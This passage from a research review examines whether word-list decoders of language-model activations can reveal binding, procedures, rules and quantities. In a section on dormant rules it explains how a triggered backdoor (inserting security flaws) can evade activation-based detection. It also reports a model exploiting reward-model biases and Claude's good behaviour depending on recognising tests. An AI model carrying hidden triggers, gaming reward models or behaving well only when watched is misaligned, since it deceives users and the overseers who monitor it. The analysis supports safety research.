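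All these accounts describe one entity at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one activation can describe two. They gave Qwen3-32B texts about eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and recorded activations from a middle layer at each full stop. Their probe could learn several codes, or slots, for the same traits. It predicted the traits of the characters described so far with 30% accuracy using one slot, 47% using two and 56% using four.

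The two most consistent slots were for the character currently being discussed and the one discussed just before. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activations over Bob's sentence encode both "the current character is cool" and "the previous character is tall". The codes for the two slots are largely unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the probe's weights for them.

The model uses the two slots for different questions. Bogdan and Lindsey replaced activations with ones from a text in which the characters or traits differed, then checked whether the answer changed. For "Who came after Alice?", replacing the previous-character information on Bob's tokens changed the answer. But for "Is anyone tall?" or "What is the tall character's name?", only replacements on Alice's own tokens changed it. The model did not use the information about her on Bob's tokens, although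 the probe could read it.

The model could still use that information, however. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered the previous-character slot so that it conflicted with the current character's trait, the model became more likely to report a conflict between neighbours. They compare this to blindsight, in which people respond to things they can't report seeing. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with the J-space, since in both cases a model holds the same information in two forms and can report only one. If the parallel holds, a J-lens list over Bob's sentence would show "cool" but omit "tall". This is still a prediction, because the evidence for the parallel comes from separate experiments on different models.

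Some sentences give a single activation more to represent. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" completes two statements at once. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models which person did what with which object. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger open models also often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence, so the words were not the difficulty.

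Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, mostly succeeded. They might form a product-like vector for each pair, use separate slots on the same token, or move one statement to the next token. The experiment could not distinguish these possibilities. In the first two cases, a word list at "food" could contain both names and both verbs, but a reader couldn't tell which name went with which verb.

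### A direct test of the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues, whose probe results on three open models were discussed earlier, ran the most direct test of whether the J-space contains roles. They wrote sentences about pairs such as a doctor and another person, varying who acted and who was mentioned first. The sentences included actives, passives, relative clauses and other constructions, so a probe could not succeed by learning that the first noun is usually the agent. The probe also had to work on noun pairs that were not in its training data.

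The probe was almost perfect on the full activation and close to chance on the J-space. It did better on a random subspace of the same size than on the J-space, so the J-space's small size can't explain the result.

Dawlah and colleagues then tested for a causal effect by changing activations along a direction that separates agents from patients and measuring the model's answers to questions such as "Who treated someone?". If this direction carried the binding, pushing activations in opposite directions along it should shrink the normal difference in answers between the sentence where the doctor is the agent and the one where the doctor is the patient. The difference shrank no more than it did with control pushes, such as those along a random direction or a direction for a person absent from the sentence. In two of the models, however, the push did change the model's answers about roles.

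As with the calculator's wrong answers, the J-space seems to carry what the model can report rather than what it acts on. The results were much the same with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that calculates a direction's effect on the output differently, so the cause is probably not specific to the J-lens.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in the other two models, deleting the ten most active lens directions damaged binding more than it damaged a comparison task that required identifying a participant from a professional cue. The model's size or its instruction tuning may explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate the two. The ablation shows that binding in this model depends on those directions, but it doesn't show that a person could read the roles from the corresponding words.

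### When position and layer supply the roles

A defender of word lists can reply that the J-lens produces a list for every layer and every token, and that the arrangement of words across these lists may supply the structure that a single list lacks.

The layers at which words appear can show the order of some computations. On the spider prompt, "spider" appears before "eight", which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it gives the number of legs. But this order doesn't establish which role each word has. "Dog" could appear a layer before "man" because the dog is the agent, because "dog" is more familiar, or because the lens reads it better.

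The positions where words appear are more useful, especially for properties. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", a reader who finds "tall" over the first sentence and "cool" over the second can match each trait to a name. This works when the text deals with one entity at a time and the lens shows only information about the current one. If the lens also picked up the slot for the previous character, "tall" would appear over Bob's sentence too.

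Position is a less reliable guide to agents and patients. "The man was bitten by the dog" puts the patient first, so a reader has to check the grammar of the text as well as the lists. This is easy when the text states the relation, but then the lens adds little to what the text already says. The tokens "dog", "man" and "bite" don't show who bit whom, although a token that specifies a role, such as "victim" over the word "man", would.

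Reading only the last position can miss information the model has. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how models keep track of objects in seven boxes as a text changes their contents. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes detected no consistent record of the boxes' overall state in the activation at the final token. A researcher would have to work out the current contents from information at earlier positions, rather than read them from a single word list.

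Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, show what a decoder needs in order to use positions properly. They gave models descriptions of relations, including who follows or helps whom, in random order and with varied wording. After each description they listed the entities again in a fixed order, and compared the activations at these repeated names. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be two of these activations. A learned matrix $B$ turns the difference between them into

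$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ indicates how closely the two entities are related, and its direction indicates the type of relation. Swapping the entities reverses its sign, so "the pilot follows the teacher" and "the teacher follows the pilot" have opposite directions. Two separate word lists have no equivalent of this difference.

The probes worked best on the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across the five kinds of relation tested, the predicted and true distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8, and the correlation for the type of relation was about 0.5 to 0.7. Probes on an untrained version of the model scored near zero, and changing activations along the learned directions shifted the model's answers. But the method needs labelled examples, and its scores fall as the number of entities grows. For agents and patients, the score for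 the type of relation fell by more than half when the descriptions included two more entities.

In the customer service example, suppose the operator instructs the model to call a paid subscription free. If "deceive" is listed at a token in those instructions, a researcher can reasonably guess that the operator is deceiving the user. If it is listed at a token in the user's message, the user may be lying or repeating the operator's lie, and the word's position doesn't distinguish the two. At the start of the model's reply, "user", "operator" and "deceive" may all be listed at a token that belongs to neither party, so their position doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

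A fixed slot for each party would help, but Bogdan and Lindsey found none in conversations between a user and an assistant, where the slots depended on who was speaking and whom the text had just described. A researcher could ask the model "Who is deceiving whom?" and read the list just before it answers. "User" or "operator" might then appear at the top, but this would show what the model is about to report, which may differ from the binding it acts on. A probe trained on conversations where the two parties swap roles would be a better test, provided the researcher already suspects deception and knows which parties to compare.

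## Can words reveal a procedure or an if-then rule?

A model can hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France without using it. It can also be ready to name the capital of whichever country comes next. This second state is an operation that applies equally to France, Japan and Peru, so none of their capitals describes it. A procedure is an operation with several steps in a certain order, and an if-then rule is an operation that applies only under some condition.

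A word list might still name an operation. "Capital" would be a reasonable label for this one, although it could also appear when the model is only reading about capitals. Other operations, such as "take the last item on the list and translate it", have no one-word name.

### How a function vector starts a task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow". The prompt doesn't include the instruction to give opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for where a model stores the inferred task.

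They averaged the activations at the last token of many such prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while it read a single word without examples. The model gave the opposite of that word 24% of the time.

To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. If the right answer became more likely, that head had carried something useful. In GPT-J, the function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most useful heads:

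$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of those heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on correct prompts for the task. To use the vector, researchers add it to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, at a layer about a third of the way through the network.

On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the largest Llama 2 model from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

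A function vector starts a task without containing the steps. It has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it carry out the task. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in a computer program, which lets the program call a function without repeating its code. Even a perfect readout of the vector might therefore give only the name of the task, while the steps stay in the weights. How the vectors encode the task is still unclear, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), and they also emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data.

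### Steering that works where decoding fails

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared the behavior that function vectors can produce in a model with what the logit lens can read. In several cases, steering worked even though the lens could not find the answer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in those cases.

The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, Spanish translation, the colours of objects and the first letter of a word. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf computed function vectors more simply than Todd and colleagues did, by taking the average activation on 15 prompts with correct examples and subtracting the average on 15 prompts without any. Nadaf added each vector to the last token's activation,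 tried several layers and strengths, and reported the best result.

A vector from one of the eight templates can be tested on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models. Most vectors transferred well. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors reached 74% accuracy both on their own template and on the others, while the accuracy of Spanish vectors fell from 83% on their own template to 66% on the others. What these vectors encode therefore seems to depend little on the wording of the prompt.

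Steering counted as correct if the right answer appeared in the first few tokens the model generated, usually five. For decoding, Nadaf ran the prompts without the vector and applied the logit lens at every layer. Decoding counted as correct if the answer's first token was among the lens's top ten, and the score came from the best layer. A task passed a test if accuracy on it exceeded 10%. The table shows the results for the 72 combinations of task and model.

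| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

The two methods usually agreed, but in some of the ten cases where only steering worked, the gap was very large. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering reached 96% and the lens 5%. For capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 88% and the lens 6%, although another table in the paper gives 67% for steering on that task when averaged over templates. The lens did better in some cases in the appendix, such as Spanish translation in the base Mistral model, where it scored 100% and steering 92%, even though the paper states that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task and model.

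### Two attempts to find the missing answers

The logit lens can fail because a layer uses different coordinates from the output, so Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens. This check started from 14 cases in which only steering worked, compared with ten in the main comparison. At least one of the extra four involves reversing a sentence's sentiment, a task the main comparison scored differently. The tuned lens closed the gap in only one of the 14 cases, raising the score for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 5% to 13%.

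Nadaf concludes that different coordinates can't explain the gap, but the tuned lens in this study was much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues introduced. It could stretch and shift each number in an activation separately but could not mix them, so it could not undo a rotation. This limit seems to make the lens's failure weaker evidence, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because the failure of a limited decoder is little evidence of what a better one would find.

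The second check used a probe with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear patterns. Nadaf trained it to predict the answer from the activation and tested it on new words. A control probe was trained on the same activations with shuffled answers, to show how well a probe could do when the activations and answers were unrelated. The real probe clearly beat the control in five of the ten cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens recovered 8% of first letters, the probe 91% and the control 35%.

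The paper describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tested. Three of them concern the colours of objects, where the probe scored 82% to 88% but the control scored higher. Ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours, so this test could hardly have detected a real link.

The probe also missed answers that were clearly present. For capitals in the base Gemma, the logit lens found 93% and the probe found none. This is probably because nearly every country has a different capital, so a probe tested on new countries has to produce names that were not in its training data. Its failure on synonyms in Mistral, another of the five cases, may have the same cause.

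### Was the lens looking for the right thing?

The main comparison has a more basic problem, because it uses lens readings from runs in which the model had not received the function vector. Steering changes what the model computes, so the answer may be missing from an unsteered run because the model was not computing it. Its absence therefore doesn't show whether the vector itself is readable.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, and the results differed between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for colours raised the lens's success from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama, the right capital stayed below 8% at every layer, even though the steered model often produced it.

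The Llama result is hard to explain. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so if the model is about to write "Paris", the lens must show "Paris" there. The measurements apparently included that layer. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens is scored only on the first. The model may begin with something like "the city of", or the scoring may have looked for a different form of the token.

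Decoding the function vector itself is a more direct test. Averaged over tasks, at most 3.5% of its top 50 tokens were correct answers in any of the models, even though some vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. The top tokens for the past-tense vector included "deo", "aber" and "aday". Only the first-letter vector gave recognisable tokens, which were single characters but not the right ones.

This is the study's best evidence that a word list can miss an operation, but the score counted only decoded tokens that were answers to the task. A vector that decoded to "opposite" or "capital" would also have scored zero, even though a reader could recognize the task from that word. The paper's example tokens don't name the tasks either, but they cover only a few vectors.

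The conference abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that vocabulary-based tools are "blind" to this kind of steering in the most widely deployed model families. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and short answers, and did not test the J-lens. The experiment does show that a vector can control what a model does even when the vector's top words look like noise, so a safety researcher should not dismiss a vector because its top words are meaningless.

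### Function vectors that read as words

Earlier studies found much more readable vectors. When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to their vectors, most of the top words were typical answers for the task. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plurals vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector came closer to naming the operation, with "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". The English–French vector gave nonsense.

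*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) decoded activations from LLaMA 13B after the model had read examples of French-to-English translation. The top tokens included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. A safety researcher would hope for a word list like this because it names an operation that the prompt only demonstrates.

Several differences could explain why Nadaf's vectors were less readable. Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of selected heads, while Nadaf subtracted whole activations, which may leave more unrelated information in the result. The two studies also used different models, and Nadaf's vectors tended to work best in early layers, where logit lens readings are least reliable.

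Even a readable list of decoded words may leave out what makes the vector work. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors from the decoded words. They found a vector that decoded to the same 100 most likely words with the same probabilities, and used it as a function vector. Then they repeated this with all 50,000 or so tokens. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

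| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capital letters | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| Capitals of countries | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Past tense | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Plurals | 47% | 23% | 27% |

For antonyms, a hundred words with exact probabilities preserved almost none of the vector's effect, while the complete set of scores preserved most of it. This fits the mathematics of the readout, in which the complete scores nearly determine an activation's direction but a short list does not. The most striking case is the French vector, whose top words are nonsense even though the full distribution recovers nearly all of its effect. The operation must therefore be encoded in the thousands of small differences further down the list. The match between distributions was never exact,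 and the results for capitals varied widely between runs, which may be why that row shows the opposite pattern.

A list can also track a procedure while the model carries it out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The J-lens identified the task as counting and listed "halfway" and "done" as the model progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. A reader can learn from these words how far the model has got, but not how it gets from one number to the next, since the same words would fit a model counting backwards.

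### How brain researchers read rules

Wallis, Anderson and Miller, in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules* (2001), recorded from neurons at the front of the brain in two monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a short delay, a second one. Under the "match" rule, it had to release a lever if the pictures were the same. Under the "nonmatch" rule, it had to release the lever if they were different. A cue given with the first picture, such as a drop of juice or a coloured background, indicated which rule applied.

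Of the 492 neurons, 41% responded to the rule, no matter which picture the monkey saw or which cue signaled the rule. One of them fired about 25 times a second under the match rule and 13 times under the other. During the delay, the monkey could not know whether it would have to release the lever, so their activity was not simply preparation for a movement. The monkeys also applied the rules correctly to 70% of new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. Like a function vector, the neurons' activity represented what to do with a picture rather than any particular picture.

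In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) tested whether brain activity reveals which operation a person has chosen to perform. Eight people secretly decided whether to add or subtract, waited between 3 and 11 seconds, and then saw two numbers. Their answer then appeared at a random position among the options on a screen, so they could not plan the button press in advance. From fMRI activity during the wait, a classifier identified the chosen operation with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in a region of the medial prefrontal cortex, where the two choices produced different patterns of activity but the same overall level.

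Once the calculation began, the classifier no longer worked in that region, and a different region further back became informative. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes said that the brain has to copy an intention from one region to another to carry it out. Someone who read only one region would have missed the operation either before or during the calculation.

Later work suggests that such codes can be specific to a situation. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, a classifier trained on people who had one reason for an action also worked when they had another, but not when the context of the action changed. Many of Nadaf's function vectors did work on prompts with quite different wording, though a new template is a smaller change than a new situation.

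### Compound rules and practised movements

The brain seems to reuse its codes for simple rules when it represents more complicated ones. In *Compositionality of Rule Representations in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes, 2012), people remembered and applied either single rules or compounds of them. Classifiers trained only on the single rules could also decode the compounds.

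In another study, Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012) found that the brain encoded the order of rules partly separately from the rules themselves. They varied which rules people had to follow and in what order. Regions including the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex encoded the current rule, the right premotor cortex encoded the order, and the dorsal striatum encoded both. A decoder applied only to the regions that encoded the current rule could list the rules correctly but omit their order.

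Function vectors also combine to some extent. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to take the last country on a list and give its capital. They added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten worked examples instead. The same arithmetic failed on other tasks, including translation into French. A word list for such a combined vector might contain "last" and "capital", but the reader would have to work out how they fit together.

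Practised movements are a clear example of the problem of order. Wiestler and Diedrichsen (2013), in *Skill learning strengthens cortical representations of motor sequences*, trained 16 people for four days on four finger sequences. Each sequence used all five fingers once, so an unordered list of the fingers would have been the same for all four. A classifier could still identify the sequence from fMRI patterns with about 55% accuracy in the best regions, compared with 25% for guessing. Practised sequences were easier to tell apart than new ones, even though they caused no more activity overall.

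One of those best regions was the primary motor cortex, which controls movement most directly. But Yokoi and Diedrichsen's later map of finger sequences, as announced by the Japanese research institute NICT (2019), places single finger presses in the primary motor cortex and larger groups of presses elsewhere. *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning* likewise found that training changed the activity patterns in premotor and parietal areas but not in the primary motor cortex. Decoding a sequence from a region therefore doesn't establish that the region stores the skill.

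The representations of groups of presses and of whole sequences overlapped in the new map. Yokoi told BrainsCAN, a research programme at Western University in Canada, that the brain represents sequences in "partly hierarchical, yet partly flat ways". Ohno, Nomoto and Inokuchi (2025), in *The medial prefrontal cortex encodes procedural rules as sequential neuronal activity*, report that a procedure can also correspond to a series of activity patterns over time. A reading from one moment would then show one stage of the procedure, much as "halfway" does in the J-lens.

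### Choosing from two answers or from fifty thousand

In all the classifier studies, the experimenters chose the alternatives in advance and recorded labelled examples of each. Haynes's classifier could output only "add" or "subtract", even if someone had decided to multiply. Haynes said in 2007 that the method could not become a general mind reader because researchers must first observe people thinking the thoughts they want to detect.

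Unlike a probe, a vocabulary-based decoder does not require researchers to suspect a particular operation beforehand, and any token may rank first. But the decoder has not learned which differences in the activation distinguish one operation from another. The brain studies are therefore evidence for what a probe could find in a language model, not what a vocabulary-based decoder could. The rule neurons and finger sequences have no obvious translation into words, and researchers did not need one to decode them.

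Even a decoder that finds the right rule may not predict behaviour. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* tested whether people make more mistakes with complicated instructions because the brain represents the rules less clearly. The patterns in the prefrontal cortex were, if anything, slightly clearer for the harder rules. The paper suggests that people may remember the rule correctly but fail to carry it out. Similarly, models in Kawada and Kellis's experiments rejected a wrong answer when asked and then used it anyway.

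### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule adds another difficulty, because it may not be in use when someone looks for it. Suppose a company tells its assistant, "If the customer asks for a refund, mention the fee." When the model processes this sentence, its activations contain something about the rule, even though no customer has asked for a refund yet. The model can retrieve that information through attention at later tokens.

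A word list over the instruction might contain "refund", "fee" and "if". It would not show which word belongs to the condition and which to the action, so it would fit "If the customer mentions the fee, offer a refund" equally well. This is the binding problem again, with conditions and actions in place of agents and patients. In this case a researcher can read the instruction to find out.

A rule can leave a measurable trace in an animal's brain activity before the animal applies it. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex of rats that had to switch between strategies. From these recordings, researchers could identify which of two strategies a rat was following, with up to 81% accuracy around the time of its response. Accuracy was 73% three seconds before the cue and never fell below 64%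 in the 20 seconds between trials.

A dormant rule is different. Training has put it into the weights, and nothing in the current text refers to it. Take a single neuron that computes

$$n = \max(0,\; x + y - 1.5)$$

where $x$ is 1 if a secret trigger is present and $y$ is 1 if the user asks for code. The neuron then adds $n$ times a vector for "insert a security flaw" to the residual stream. With both conditions met, $n$ is 0.5. If either is missing, $n$ is 0 and the neuron adds nothing, so the activation is exactly what it would be in a model without the rule. No decoder of that activation can find the rule, whether it produces words, sentences or a probe's yes or no.

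The J-lens would have a second problem with this neuron. If the lens's matrix is computed from texts without the trigger, a small change in $x$ or $y$ leaves $n$ at zero, so the derivative through the neuron is also zero. The matrix would therefore not capture the link between these inputs and the flaw. Once the trigger appears, the lens might show the trigger and the request in earlier layers, but it could show the flaw only after the neuron had fired. Real models spread a rule over many neurons, which often do not switch off completely, so a rule may leave faint traces on ordinary prompts, though these may not be recognisable.

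A backdoored model, such as the sleeper agent described earlier, follows an if-then rule that someone trained into it. The linear detector for the sleeper agent picks up this rule only when the rule is active, and it may be responding partly to the trigger itself. Researchers could test this by ablating the detector's direction and checking whether the harmful behaviour stops.

If they know the trigger, they can build the detector by training a probe on prompts with and without it. If they don't, they need a more general contrast, such as activations from harmful and harmless behaviour, and have to hope that the backdoor resembles that contrast. A word list doesn't require the trigger or a contrast, but it works only if the active state is close to some word.

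Some dispositions learned in training appear as words before anything triggers them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-lens in similar situations where nobody interrupted. The model also behaved better in those situations, and ablating the new content removed most of the improvement. This case favoured the J-lens because the researchers had trained the model to put these principles into words. The lens may reveal less about a backdoor that quietly changes a line of code.

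Even when a lens picks up a disposition, the words may not state the rule. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Its J-lens lists contained "reward" and "bias", which would rightly worry a safety researcher but don't specify when the model exploits a bias or what it does. In some safety tests, Claude's lists included "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise absent. The words indicated that the situation seemed to be a test, but the ablation was needed to show that the model's good behaviour depended on this.

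Whether a decoder can reveal a dormant rule depends largely on when it is used. A developer who checks a model before release uses prompts that probably lack the trigger, so a word list with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence about what the model would do if the trigger appeared. To find the rule at that stage, the developer has to guess the trigger or examine the weights. A monitor that reads the activations of every conversation after release has a better chance, because the trigger has to appear before the model can act on it. But the monitor may have only a few tokens in which to flag the rule, and it will miss the rule if its active state decodes to something like "deo", "aber" and "aday".

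## Can words show quantities, maps and uncertainty that have no names?

A quantity can take far more values than a language has words for. A model that wraps text at a fixed width has to track how much room is left on the line, and one that plays chess from written moves has to track where every piece is. Models often represent such states as points on a curve or surface, where a point's position gives the value. Neighbouring points may share a word, and many have none. A vocabulary-based decoder has one direction for each token, so it can measure how close an activation is to each named value, but it has no token for the curve itself.

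### A number on two circles

Suppose a model places the numbers from 0 to 99 around a circle, ten to a turn. Each step is 36 degrees, so the number $n$ sits at

$$(\cos 36n^\circ,\ \sin 36n^\circ)$$

Suppose also that each number's token has a direction pointing to that number's place. The token for $m$ then scores $\cos 36(n-m)^\circ$. If the activation encodes 40, the token "40" scores 1, while "39" and "41" both score 0.81. The token "41" would score the same for 40 and 42, so a single token's score shows how far the encoded number is from the token's number, but not on which side. The exact scores of two tokens determine the side, unless their directions are the same or opposite.

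The numbers 30, 40 and 50 fall at the same point on this circle because each full turn covers 10 numbers. A second circle, whose full turn covers 100 numbers, separates them. The table shows the sum of the scores from both circles when the activation encodes 40.

| Token | Ten-number circle | Hundred-number circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 or 50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
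| 39 or 41 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 31 or 49 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| 38 or 42 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| 35 or 45 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The activation determines the number exactly, but the order of the decoder's list does not follow numerical distance. For example, "50" ranks near the top, far above "45". An activation for 40.5 would make "40" and "41" tie for first place, and a reader could not distinguish this from uncertainty between the two.

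One J-lens list in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a similar mixture. The researchers told the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Two circles could explain why numbers ten away appear beside close neighbours, but a simpler explanation may be that round numbers are the ones likely to have a single-token name when spelled out. The readings were also unreliable. In Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line length, depending on the wording of the instruction.

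### Adding by rotation

Real models do use circles like these. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They first gave GPT-J single numbers and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Its activations had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one component rose steadily with the size of the number. They described this with a straight line and four circles:

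$$h_a \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right]_{T\,=\,2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

Here $a$ is the number and $C$ is a fitted matrix that turns the nine values in the brackets into an activation. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

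The model can add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the ten-number circle, 3 is at 108 degrees and 4 is at 144. These add up to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring both helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a number token. A word list might show the answer once the model has built it, but no token stands for the rotation.

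To test whether the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced that number's activation with the point on the fitted helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the answer to the original sum by 7.21 at the best layer. Inserting the complete original activation raised it by 8.34, and inserting that activation's largest principal components, a general-purpose summary, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including integer division, so it is probably not the model's whole code for numbers.

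### Why a count needs more than a straight line

A model could represent a quantity by how far an activation lies along one direction, but Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use several dimensions to represent the character count behind line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

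The curve helps the model tell neighbouring counts apart. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would need some very long activations, and normalisation would push the counts at the far end close together. On a curve, neighbouring counts can stay apart while all the activations have similar lengths.

A model can also rotate a curve, as Haiku does to detect the end of a line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to the curve for the line width, so the two match best when the line is almost full. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

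Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough. Ablating these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

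Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and patching, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. A learned dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder, was a better starting point. Ten of its features each responded to a range of counts, with wider ranges for higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

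Haiku builds this curve in its first layers. If Sonnet 4.5 does the same, the J-lens would probably miss the count there whatever shape the count takes, because its lists are mostly noise before layer 38. So the curve is only one possible reason why no numbers appeared in the lists while Sonnet was wrapping text.

### Swapping countries and swapping numbers

In the J-lens paper, swaps at normal strength worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. This is more direct evidence of a mismatch between numbers and tokens. Swaps had partial success with months and little success with animals. Doubling the swap strength raised the total across all four categories from 76 to 101 of 192.

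When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, and the new answer often appeared lower in its ranking. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets this as a sign that the swap moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. Before any swap, number words appeared most weakly in the lens. This fits both of the paper's explanations, that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or that its code for them does not match the number tokens.

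The helix suggests how such a mismatch could make a swap fail. If the direction for "three" captures only part of the number's position on several circles, the rest still encodes three after the swap. Later layers then receive a mixture in which the original number may dominate. This is a guess about Claude, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in other models.

The model does at least some of its numerical calculations in the J-space. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for the length of a line, swapping number tokens changed its answer. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed the intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71. The next result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came last. Patching experiments confirmed that the intermediate results mattered at these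 depths.

The two explanations are also hard to separate, because token directions define the J-space, so a number code that doesn't line up with them is outside it by definition. We don't yet know whether the model can use that code as flexibly as it uses a country's direction. To test this, researchers could find the helix in Claude and move a number along it in several tasks, such as naming the number, calculating with it and giving its first letter. If all the answers changed, the number would belong to the workspace in every sense except that the J-lens cannot name it.

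### Boards without words

In game-playing models, the vocabulary limits what a vocabulary-based decoder can show. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its tokens are the squares where a player can place a disc. A vocabulary-based decoder could list likely moves, but it has no token for "there is a black disc here". The moves may not identify the board either, because two different boards can allow the same ones.

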